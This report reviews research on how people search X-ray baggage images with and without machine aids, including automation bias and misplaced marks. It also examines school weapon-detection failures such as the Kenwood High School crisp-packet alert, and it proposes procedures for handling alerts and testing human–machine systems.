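A second search by the same person helps most when the first miss was random. A person who misses 20% of targets at random has only a 4% chance of missing the same target twice. If the target itself causes the miss, the person is likely to miss it again. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) showed people the same displays twice and found that most errors in a search for slightly degraded letters were random.

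*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes a similar experiment with 22 participants. When a display contained two clearly visible targets, people missed a target on both occasions in 4.8% of displays, which is consistent with random misses at a rate of about 22% each time. When one of the targets was faint, they did so in 17.8% of displays.

A second look should therefore catch many knives that are plainly visible beside a hat, but fewer that are faint or hidden under a laptop. *Errors in visual search* found that a simple way of drawing attention to faint targets somewhat reduced repeated misses. Opening the bag or viewing it from another angle would be a more dependable way to find a hidden knife.

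Making screeners wait does not necessarily make them search again. Chen and Howe report that enforced delays reduced misses in some simple tasks, where people had pressed "absent" too quickly, but not in a difficult search.

### A second reader

The evidence that a second reader helps catch rare hazards is weak. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised by Chen and Howe, two people who searched the same images missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone. When one missed a target, the other usually did too.

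This seems to contradict the finding that most misses are random. One possible explanation is that both people had become reluctant to flag anything because targets were rare, so they passed over the same unclear objects. If so, a second screener would help more with a knife the first happened not to notice than with one that looked doubtful to both.

Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian cancer screening service, has two radiologists read each image and a third make the decision when they disagree. Chen and Howe compared a laboratory version of this procedure with one in which a single reader saw many extra images, all containing a target, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Both procedures gave the first readers the same number of images.

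In two experiments with young adults, the readers with extra images flagged more real targets but also tended to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from non-targets. In the first experiment, they took 22.8 seconds on average to report that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds for the paired readers, so the work was not equal even though the number of images was.

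Chen and Howe do not recommend a clinical trial of their procedure. The result is more useful for baggage screening, because a search after a false alarm is much less serious than an unnecessary biopsy. An airport might accept more false alarms to catch more knives if it has enough staff to open the bags.

### Inserted test images

Threat image projection is the usual way to raise prevalence at a checkpoint. Airports insert hazards into about 1% to 4% of images, according to Buser. Real weapons appear in a far smaller share of bags, but most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used a prevalence of 2% to 5% as their low-prevalence condition. Inserting hazards at this rate may therefore reduce the effect of low prevalence without removing it.

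Adding larger numbers of targets works better. In a 2007 baggage experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers added ten blocks of 40 images, with a target in half the images, and gave feedback only in those blocks. People then missed no larger a share of targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the seven remedies in that research, only this one helped people find rare targets.

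A later study with professional baggage screeners also found that such blocks made them more willing to flag bags. Unlike the 2007 experiment, it found that the blocks also improved their ability to tell hazards from harmless objects.

The benefit fades over a few dozen images, or a few minutes at six seconds each. An airport that copied the 2007 design would have to add 40 test images for every 100 real ones, so short blocks of test images at the start of a screener's session may be more practical. The blocks should include the rare kinds of knife that the airport most wants to find, because frequent bottles or guns may not help screeners find those knives.

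False feedback can also make people readier to report real targets. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers did this by telling people they had missed targets that were never there. This would be a poor idea at an airport, because screeners who discovered the deception would have reason to distrust their genuine results.

### Training

Training can help screeners recognise what they see, but the improvement may be narrow. In an experiment by McCarley (2004), 16 young adults became better at finding knives in X-ray images, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of different sizes, according to Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. Eye tracking showed that practice helped them recognise a knife when they looked at it, but did not make them more likely to look at it. Training should therefore use many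 different knives and continue when new types appear.

Learning to recognise harmless objects may be just as useful. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) trained three groups of 20 novices. One group learned 14 categories of threat, another 14 categories of safe item, and the third both. All three groups then searched bags of six objects, for five seconds per bag.

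The groups that had learned safe items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than the group that had learned only threats. Sensitivity (0 means guessing) was 1.34 to 1.55 in the group that learned only safe items and 0.81 to 1.17 in the threats-only group, depending on how many familiar items the bags contained. But people who had learned only safe items were more inclined to call a bag safe. When hazards are rare, that tendency could offset some of the benefit, so training on both kinds of object seems better. The experiment used novices and put a threat in half of the bags, and its results may not hold for experienced screeners.

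### Breaks

European rules require screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of continuous screening. In Buser's one-hour experiment, half of the screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the others worked without breaks. The breaks made no difference to detection, but the screeners without them reported more distress.

A four-month study at an international airport gave a similar result. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes, while another followed the 20-minute rule. The detection rate for inserted threats fell over time only when screeners had to view many images per minute. Those who screened for longer did not report more distress, but they could stop early whenever they felt tired. Buser suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

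US screeners have had a 30-minute limit, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where it came from. Breaks may still be worth keeping for the screeners' well-being. To find more knives, though, an airport should first make sure screeners don't have to rush, because detection fell over time only when they viewed many images a minute.

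## How machine advice changes what reviewers find

The people in the previous section searched without help. Software that marks suspicious objects on the screen changes where screeners look and how readily they flag a bag.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice instead of judging the evidence. It leads to two errors. A screener who accepts a false alarm sends a harmless bag to be searched, which wastes a few minutes. A screener who clears a bag because the machine marked nothing in it lets through any knife the machine missed.

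Screeners can also trust the machine too little. After many false alarms, they may start dismissing correct alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

Researchers use two numbers to describe how reviewers respond to machine advice. Compliance is the share of images with an alarm that the reviewer flags, and reliance is the share of images without an alarm that the reviewer clears. High compliance is good only if the alarms are true, and high reliance only if the machine has missed nothing.

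### An aid that never missed a hazard

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Everyone judged 265 greyscale scans, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Half of each group had a machine aid, which they could set to give no advice, to frame the whole bag or to frame the suspicious object. The aid was right 75% of the time. It always raised an alarm when there was a hazard, but it sometimes raised false alarms or framed a harmless object when the hazard was elsewhere in the bag.

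The table shows the results. The shares of flagged bags are estimates from the reported averages.

| Group | Sensitivity | Hazards flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Hazards correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the aid | 2.29 | 76% | 6% | 74% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 84% | 9% | 78% |
| Students without the aid | 1.15 | 48% | 11% | 42% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 67% | 15% | 57% |

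The aid made the students better at telling hazards from harmless objects. The screeners' sensitivity hardly changed, but they flagged bags more readily, so they caught more hazards and raised more false alarms. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes this shift as fewer alarms. Some of the extra catches were probably lucky. The gap between hazards flagged and hazards correctly located was wider with the aid, which suggests that people flagged some dangerous bags because of a frame around a harmless object.

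The screeners complied with 76% of the alarms and the students with 58%. When there was no alarm, the screeners cleared 96% of the images and the students 88%. Clearing nearly every unmarked image was sensible here, because the aid never missed. A real detector can miss knives, so the same habit could let some through. This experiment can't show how many.

### Bombs that the aid missed

In a 2022 experiment on bombs hidden in electronic devices, Huegli and colleagues tested an aid that missed some of the bombs. The analysis covered 98 screeners, who each judged 384 images, 16 of them with a bomb built into a laptop or another device. One group saw the devices in trays without the aid, another saw them in trays with it, and a third saw them inside packed bags with it. The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the images without a bomb.

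Screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the aid. That may be right, but bombs inside electronics are hard to see anyway, and no group searched the packed bags without an aid, so we can't tell how much of the 82% came from misplaced trust and how much from the difficulty of the search. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs.

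A later experiment suggests difficulty matters a great deal. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave screeners an aid that again marked 75% of the bombs, but this time the bombs were not built into electronics. The screeners found 90% to 93% of all bombs. Even if they accepted every correct mark, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the aid missed.

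People therefore seem able to make up for a missing alarm when they can easily recognise the hazard themselves. A knife beside a hat in an X-ray image should be easy to recognise, but a knife under a laptop is more like the bombs in electronics.

Direct evidence on knives may come from CASRA, which has run an eye-tracking experiment with screeners and APIDS software. CASRA wanted to find out how much a correct mark helps, whether a miss by the software does harm, and whether screeners concentrate less when they have the software. It promised to share the results after analysing the data, but none seem to be public as of December 2026.

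In the earlier example of 100 knives, the machine misses ten, and people who view every image find eight of those. They would find only four if the absence of an alarm halved their detection rate. If all 100 knives lay beside hats and the machine missed every one, people would find 40 at this halved rate, compared with 80 without a machine, so the checkpoint would be better off switching the machine off.

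### True alarms that screeners ignore

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with three simulated aids for detecting explosives. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, which lack a detonator and wiring and often look like any other organic material. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) gives the details:

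| Aid | Explosives marked | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Share of alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High detection | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| High detection, switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were true (last two columns), but they followed true alarms more often than false ones. With the high-detection aid, they still ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They found 79% to 88% of the complete bombs with each of the three aids, including the one that marked only 21% of the explosives.

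The share of true alarms is far lower at a real checkpoint. According to CASRA, simulated explosives appear in about 1% to 2% of checkpoint images, and real ones are much rarer. If 1.5% of images contained an explosive, only about 6% of alarms from the high-detection aid would be true, compared with about 15% from the aid with few false alarms. Nobody has shown that screeners would then follow only 6% of alarms, but the pattern in the table raises the worry that they would follow fewer.

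Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half are true. CASRA's version of this instruction is to send every bag with an alarm for a further search. If 1.5% of images contain explosives, an aid that detects 80% of them would need a false alarm rate of about 1.2% for half of its alarms to be true. CASRA expected the newest CT systems to achieve a rate of perhaps 5%, so in practice the advice applies to nearly every system.

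### Advice on screen or an automatic decision

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, directly compared the two ways of using such alarms. They ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with automated aids. Some screeners worked without an aid, while others saw the aid's marks and could dismiss them. In the third condition, any bag that triggered the machine's alarm automatically counted as rejected.

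The automatic decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable for an airport. Screeners with less than a year's experience became substantially better at detecting both complete bombs and bare explosives with the aid. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives.

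A co-author, Sterchi (2019), is less favourable to on-screen advice. *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* reports that the aid improved the detection of bare explosives only if screeners could not overrule it. This fits the 2020 experiment, in which screeners dismissed many true alarms on the same kind of material. People seem most inclined to overrule the machine on objects they cannot identify, where they most need its help.

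Automatic decisions can cause queues. Sterchi's simulations showed that a checkpoint processes fewer bags per hour as the machine's false alarm rate rises, though quick searches of the flagged bags reduce the slowdown.

### A mark in the wrong place

A mark can also draw attention to a harmless object while the hazard lies elsewhere in the image. Researchers call this a miscue. In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested whether miscues from an explosives aid make screeners miss guns and knives, which the aid was not designed to find.

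They analysed 99 screeners, each of whom judged 534 colour images showing the bag from two sides, with a limit of 15 seconds per image. About 12% of the images contained a bomb, 6% a gun and 6% a knife. The aid raised 32 false alarms in every group, but in different places:

- One group saw all the false alarms on harmless bags.
- Another saw them all on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere, so half of the 32 knife images had a miscue.
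- A mixed group saw half of each kind, so a quarter of the knife images had a miscue.

Screeners in both groups with miscues missed more knives than those who saw false alarms only on harmless bags, with detection rates about eight percentage points lower. Gun detection fell less, probably because guns are larger and vary less in shape.

The eight-point difference is an average over all knife images, with and without a miscue. If the miscues caused all of it, they lowered detection on the affected images by about 16 points in the group where half the images had one, and by about 32 points in the mixed group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the mixed group had a harder time because a wrong mark did not reliably mean that something else was in the bag. That could explain part of the difference, but so could chance differences between the groups.

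It isn't clear how the marks affected the search. The researchers suggest that screeners may have stopped looking after dealing with the mark, but response times did not differ between the groups. Eye tracking could help settle the question.

Radiologists have a similar problem. Huegli and colleagues cite work by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) and Kunar and colleagues (2017) on reading breast images with a computer's marks. The marks helped more when they were on a cancer than when they were in the wrong place, and a wrong mark had a larger effect than in the baggage experiment. In an eye-tracking study by Drew and colleagues (2012), people mainly inspected the marked areas. In a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searched greyscale baggage scans for knives and missed most of the knives when the mark was on something else.

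If a bag holds a gun and a knife and the machine marks only the gun, the mark may draw attention away from the knife, but a complete hand search should still find it. A mark on a harmless object is worse, because a screener who correctly decides that a marked block of cheese isn't an explosive may consider the alarm settled and clear the bag with a knife still in it.

An explosives aid with a 20% false alarm rate would mark something harmless in about 20 of every 100 bags that hold a knife. If screeners usually find 80% of knives but only 64% when a harmless item is marked, the false alarms would make them miss about three more of the 100 knives. This estimate is rough, and Huegli and colleagues expect the effect to be larger at real checkpoints, where hazards are rarer than in the experiment.

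CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends telling screeners to inspect the whole image whenever the aid raises an alarm. This is sensible but may not be enough, because the researchers had already told screeners in the experiment that a false alarm could appear with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. Searching every bag with an alarm, which Huegli and colleagues also recommend, relies less on screeners' attention. The search has to cover knives too, because a swab for traces of explosives won't find them.

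### How to show the advice

A box around a suspicious object shows the screener where to look, which saves time but can draw attention away from everything outside it. A frame around the whole bag warns the screener without singling out any object. Chavaillaz and colleagues thought the frame might combine the advantages of searching with and without a box, but their participants chose the setting themselves, so the experiment can't show which works better. Naming the class should also help, because a screener who sees the label "knife" knows what to check for inside the box, but none of the experiments in this section tested this.

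Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested students in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30% of the images contained a gun, knife, scissors or cutter. One version of the screening aid showed only "Danger" or "Safe". Another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" when it was less confident. Three groups of six students each worked with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

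With the two plain messages, students added less as the aid became more reliable, with sensitivity about 70%, 41% and then 11% higher than the aid's own. With the four graded messages, students with the most reliable aid had a sensitivity of 1.87, lower than the 2.56 the aid would have achieved alone. The choice of messages made no significant difference at the two lower levels of reliability.

This surprising result comes from six people. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes the human-machine teams look better than they were.

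Graded messages could help screeners catch hazards that the aid misses. In 100 images, Zhou's most reliable aid would report no hazard in 66, three of which would contain one. The graded version would label nine of those 66 "Possible safe", including two of the three with hazards. A screener with little time could look at those nine more carefully. The students did not benefit from this, but trained screeners with explicit instructions might. Graded messages still would not help when the model is wrong with high confidence.

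Zhou also had the students try a version that hid the images it judged safe, much like alarm-only review. Students with the least reliable aid found this version unacceptable, while those with the most reliable aid trusted it most of the three versions. Yet even the most reliable aid would have hidden one in ten hazards. Reviewers never see what a workflow hides, so their trust in it is poor evidence that it is safe.

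**Advice before or after a first judgment.** In the experiments with airport screeners, the marks were on the image while people searched it. None compared this with showing the marks only after the screener had made a first decision. Delaying the marks would keep the screener from knowing during the first search whether the machine had raised an alarm, and would stop a wrong mark from steering that search. After seeing the marks, the screener could flag a bag they had planned to clear, but could not clear one they had already flagged. This would take more time per bag, and screeners might make a careless first decision if they knew the marks were coming. An airport could try it in training before changing a live checkpoint.

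### Teaching screeners about the system

One possible remedy for misplaced trust is to explain the software. In *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) randomly assigned 33 screeners to receive either basic or detailed information about an APIDS. The screeners then took a knowledge test, explained correct and incorrect suggestions the software had made on X-ray images, and rated their trust in it.

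People given detailed information about the system knew more facts about it, but they were no better at explaining its suggestions and did not trust it more. Among them, those who liked dealing with technology reported more trust than those who did not, so the same information may raise trust in some screeners and lower it in others.

The experiment had 33 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest improvement. It also did not test whether the lesson changed how many hazards screeners found. Screeners need to know when to trust the software, so simply increasing their trust would not be a good aim. Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the software's decisions and letting screeners practise with it. The examples should include plainly visible knives that the software failed to mark, since screeners will otherwise rarely learn of such misses.

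### Is a person in the loop always a safeguard?

Operators often cite the person who makes the final decision as proof that a system is safe. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* supports this arrangement, arguing that human judgment makes the system more accurate and credible. But it also warns that inspectors who rely heavily on the machine may become less alert, and that beginners may learn less.

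In the 2022 experiment with bombs in electronics, the results depended heavily on what the person was allowed to do. The table combines the reported rates for marked and unmarked bombs. Its last row assumes that a search of the bag or device finds the bomb.

| Arrangement | Bombs found, devices in trays | Bombs found, devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's alarms alone | 75% | 75% |
| Screeners see the marks and can dismiss them | 54% | 39% |
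| Staff search everything marked, and screeners can flag more | 85% | 80% |

Letting screeners dismiss the aid's marks made the result worse than using the aid alone, because they ignored 42% of the true alarms in trays and 54% of those in bags. The same screeners would have improved on the aid if they could only have added alarms. But this would require more searches, because the screeners had correctly dismissed about nine in ten of the false alarms, and staff would have to search all of those bags too.

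People did better in other experiments. Screeners found most of the complete bombs that the weakest aid in the 2020 study left unmarked, and Zhou's students outperformed their aid at all three levels of reliability when it gave plain messages. A person is a good safeguard against hazards that people recognise easily, but a weak one when the image is as hard for them as for the machine. Even so, *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* notes that people with an automated aid often perform below the statistical ideal for combining their own judgment with the aid's.

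An operator can measure how well the safeguard works at a particular checkpoint. Threat image projection could leave some of the knives it inserts unmarked, as if the software had missed them. Comparing the share of these knives that screeners find with the share they find when the software is off would show how much they trust the software when it raises no alarm.

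## Acting on the reviewer's decision: cases from school security

A reviewer who recognises a false alarm prevents harm only if everyone who could act on the alarm learns of the decision and follows it. This is harder to ensure with school cameras than at an airport checkpoint, because an alert may go to many people at once, any of whom can call the police.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

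A camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a crisp packet for a gun. The packet belonged to Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was waiting with three friends for a lift home after football practice. The system used Omnilert's software, which checked security camera images for guns at all 165 schools in the district.

Two groups of people check these alerts. As Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff look first and forward some alerts to the district. The district's safety office then validates or cancels each one, and calls the police only if it validates the alert. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations too, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The district's timeline for that evening is short:

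| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison for schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

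The reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, but armed police still came 17 minutes later. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen told a local television station that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

The principal called eleven minutes after the cancellation, and the first officer arrived six minutes later. A dispatcher who knew about the cancellation could have called the officers back during those six minutes.

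### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the case in November 2025. Investigators found that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, and investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook it. The principal told them she noticed it only after she tried to contact safety staff and spoke to police, who by then had cleared the grounds.

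The safety office had sole formal authority to decide whether an alert was real, but the principal could start an armed response because she had the picture and a police officer's number. The office could cancel its own alert, but not the police call that came from it. Similarly, WMAR reports that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on. Investigators couldn't confirm this because the district supplied no attendance records. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training.

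Cancellation is also routine, according to the inspector general's figures. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects lead to 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls to the police. Yet at Kenwood, the message cancelling the alert was easier to miss than the alert itself.

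Investigators decided that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket, and not to the packet alone. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. If the investigators are right, adding pictures of crisp packets to the training images would not be enough to prevent such errors, because other small objects held the same way could cause them.

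They also found no racial bias in the software, because it analyzes objects and movement, not race or gender. Allen's grandfather still doubts this. Allen is Black, and the grandfather asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. His question is about the principal's decision, which the finding doesn't cover. The finding isn't conclusive about the software either, because a program that never receives a person's race can still raise more false alarms for one group than another. Only a comparison of false alarm rates could rule that out.

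The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and viewing alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees them in the same form. The district agreed and said it had already retrained all administrators. At Kenwood, the principal acted without knowing that someone had cancelled the alert. Having fewer recipients and one shared display would address that problem more directly than training.

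### What the students allege

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

According to the students, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake before forwarding the alert. If scores that high are common among alerts that almost never need police, the software is badly calibrated, but a single alert isn't enough to show this.

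The students also allege that the principal did nothing to check whether the alert was still active. In their account, reported in Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), she sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police department. Their account conflicts with her statement to investigators that she had tried to reach safety staff. The students say six police cars were at the school by 7:21, two minutes before the district says the first officer arrived. They also say that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them and found no gun, and that one officer remarked "AI is not the best".

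The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The inspector general found only that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These measures differ because some of the alerts that didn't require a call involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Besides damages, the students want the court to stop the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, describes the request on its page *Omnilert Litigation*.

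Omnilert declined to discuss the lawsuit with Raw Story's reporter. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that the company told the Banner it was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families had experienced. Omnilert had earlier maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. That description is fair for the first two minutes, but it leaves out how the cancellation was displayed. The display is also part of the product, and the inspector general thought it could contribute to such mistakes.

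### The knife that raised no alarm

When a student carried a knife past the walk-through weapon scanner at Proctor High School in Utica, staff had no alarm to act on. The Evolv scanner detects the metal and shape of what people carry and does not classify photographs. Only a check independent of the scanner, such as a random bag search, would have given staff a chance to find the knife.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator that acts against deceptive advertising, describes what appears to be this case without naming the school. It alleges that in October 2022 an Evolv scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo. The Utica district later cancelled its contract, NBC Chicago reports.

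If a rate of 50% means that half of the people without a weapon set off the scanner, a school with 1,000 students has to check about 500 of them every morning, compared with 250 at a rate of 25%. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than four hours of staff time. Staff who have to get everyone to class on time may start waving people through, including someone whose weapon the scanner correctly detected.

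In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Gizmodo also reports that they missed an off-duty police officer's gun and flagged a student's lunchbox.

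The FTC also described a more sensitive setting that Evolv introduced in 2023 to find more knives. Evolv warned customers that this setting would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff. It advised schools to install conveyor belts and take harmless items aside by hand. In the FTC's view, this made the scanners more like the cheaper metal detectors that Evolv claimed to improve on.

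The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they raise false alarms or what its tests have found. It would also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The settlement does not mean that a court found the allegations true. Evolv's spokesperson responded to Gizmodo's questions by pointing to a company press release.

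In KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, a school district that uses the scanners calls them an "effective deterrent" and points to a drop in weapons on campus after the scanners arrived. Deterrence is plausible, since a student who expects a search may leave a knife at home whether or not the scanner would detect it. But if the district counts only the weapons that staff find, its figures leave out any that the scanners missed.

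### Other sensors, other errors

Omnilert's cameras prompted another police search a few weeks after Kenwood. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that police searched Parkville High School after an alert on a Friday evening. Students had to move elsewhere during the search, and officers found no weapon.

In January 2025 a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, where Omnilert's software was connected to the cameras. Matthews reports that in May 2026 an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, alleging that the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that Omnilert had not properly disclosed how much detection depends on camera position, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon.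 No court has established these claims either.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a third kind of sensor, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, and switched it off in 2026. It uses small devices near the entrance, rather than cameras, to measure how people and their belongings change Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons.

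The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was "not near" that. Even 95% would have been poor, since it could mean about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 students who walk in.

CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site, that the company does not currently support operational use, and that "environmental challenges" had made the system less reliable. The district will get its money back and is open to further tests, but for now it is keeping its older walk-through detector. This is a much better way for a product to fail, because the school learned about the errors before it relied on the system.

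Maryland has ordered an evaluation of weapon detection across its 24 school districts. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) gives 1 December 2026 as the deadline for the final report. By law, the information collected for the evaluation is not a public record, so parents may get the conclusions without the error counts behind them.

### A procedure for alerts and cancellations

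The cases suggest some rules for handling camera alerts. Nobody has tested these rules together, and they help more with false alarms than with misses, because a miss produces no alert for them to apply to.

The operator should name a small group of trained reviewers who may cancel alerts, and have at least one on duty whenever the cameras are being monitored, including evenings. One reviewer can cancel an alert when the picture is clear, but should ask a second when it isn't, because a wrong cancellation means missing a real threat. Other staff who disagree should call the reviewers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. The one necessary exception is that anyone who sees a gun in person should call the police at once, and that call should be treated as a new report regardless of any earlier cancellation.

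Everyone who received the alert must also receive the cancellation, which is harder with a longer list of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation, the chance that all of them notice it is only 46% with 15 recipients, as at Kenwood, and 86% with three. Most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police, but a single call can bring officers to the school.

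The unverified picture should therefore go only to the reviewers. But if the gun is real, the principal has a minute or two less to lock doors. A reasonable compromise is to tell the principal where the camera is and that a review is under way, without sending a picture that can be forwarded. The reviewers' decision should follow in the same message thread or on the same screen.

If no reviewer answers an alert at an airport, the bag can wait. At a school, an unanswered alert can't count as cancelled, because a person with a gun won't wait. It shouldn't count as confirmed either. Suppose reviewers fail to answer 50 of 1,000 alerts, and fewer than 1% of alerts need police, as in Baltimore County. Sending officers to every unanswered alert would lead to about 50 armed responses, and on average, fewer than one of those responses would be necessary.

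The alert should instead pass to a backup reviewer after a fixed time, perhaps one minute. If the backup also fails to answer one alert in 20, only two or three of the original 1,000 will remain unanswered. Those should go to the police with a plain statement that no person has confirmed a gun. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants school officials to confirm that the picture shows a firearm before they use an alert to summon police. This stricter rule would prevent a few more false responses, but a real gun could go unreported because both reviewers were away from their phones.

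An app can mark an alert as cancelled for everyone who opens it, and the mark should cover the picture so that nobody can zoom past it. But the app can't change screenshots that people have already taken, and these can still be shared after the alert is cancelled. Each picture should therefore have an alert number and the words "unverified: check status" inside the image, where a screenshot will include them.

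The police need access to the same status. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. If a cancellation arrives later, the dispatcher should recall the officers. If these rules had been in force at Kenwood, the principal would have opened a picture marked "cancelled" at 7:17. If she had passed it on anyway, the dispatcher would have found the cancellation in the log.

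Officers also need to know where a report came from. Those who went to Kenwood were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that presented a doubtful image as fact. The students' lawyers want dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and they want officers to have separate grounds for suspecting each person they stop. At Kenwood the software had flagged an object in one student's hand, but the police allegedly handcuffed his three friends as well.

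## Testing the model and the reviewers together, and the rules that apply

At Kenwood the software made a mistake and the reviewers cancelled its alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. Testing the software and the reviewers separately would not have found the weakness, which was in how the cancellation reached other people. An operator has to test the whole system with the people who will use it.

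### What to report instead of accuracy

In the earlier example of a million bags, clearing every bag would be 99.99% accurate, while the machine that finds 90 of the 100 hazards is only 95% accurate because of its false alarms.

A test report should instead give, for each group of images, the detection rate and false alarm rate for the machine alone, for people alone, and for the two together in the planned workflow. The table gives detection rates for the earlier example of 100 knives, 80 clearly visible and 20 under laptops. It again assumes that human and machine errors are independent within each group.

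| Knives | Machine alone | People alone | Either can stop a bag | People view only alarms and can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 98% | 90% | almost 100% | 88% |
| Under a laptop | 60% | 40% | 76% | 24% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 95% | 75% |

A buyer who saw only the bottom row would not learn that alarm-only review misses three quarters of the knives under laptops.

The combined detection rate can't be worked out from the separate rates for people and machine. Suppose the machine finds 90% of knives and people find 80%. Even if the machine's marks had no effect on how people search, alarm-only review could find anything from 70% to 80%, depending on how often both miss the same knife. Since the marks do affect how people search, only a joint test gives a dependable figure.

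### How many tests a low miss rate needs

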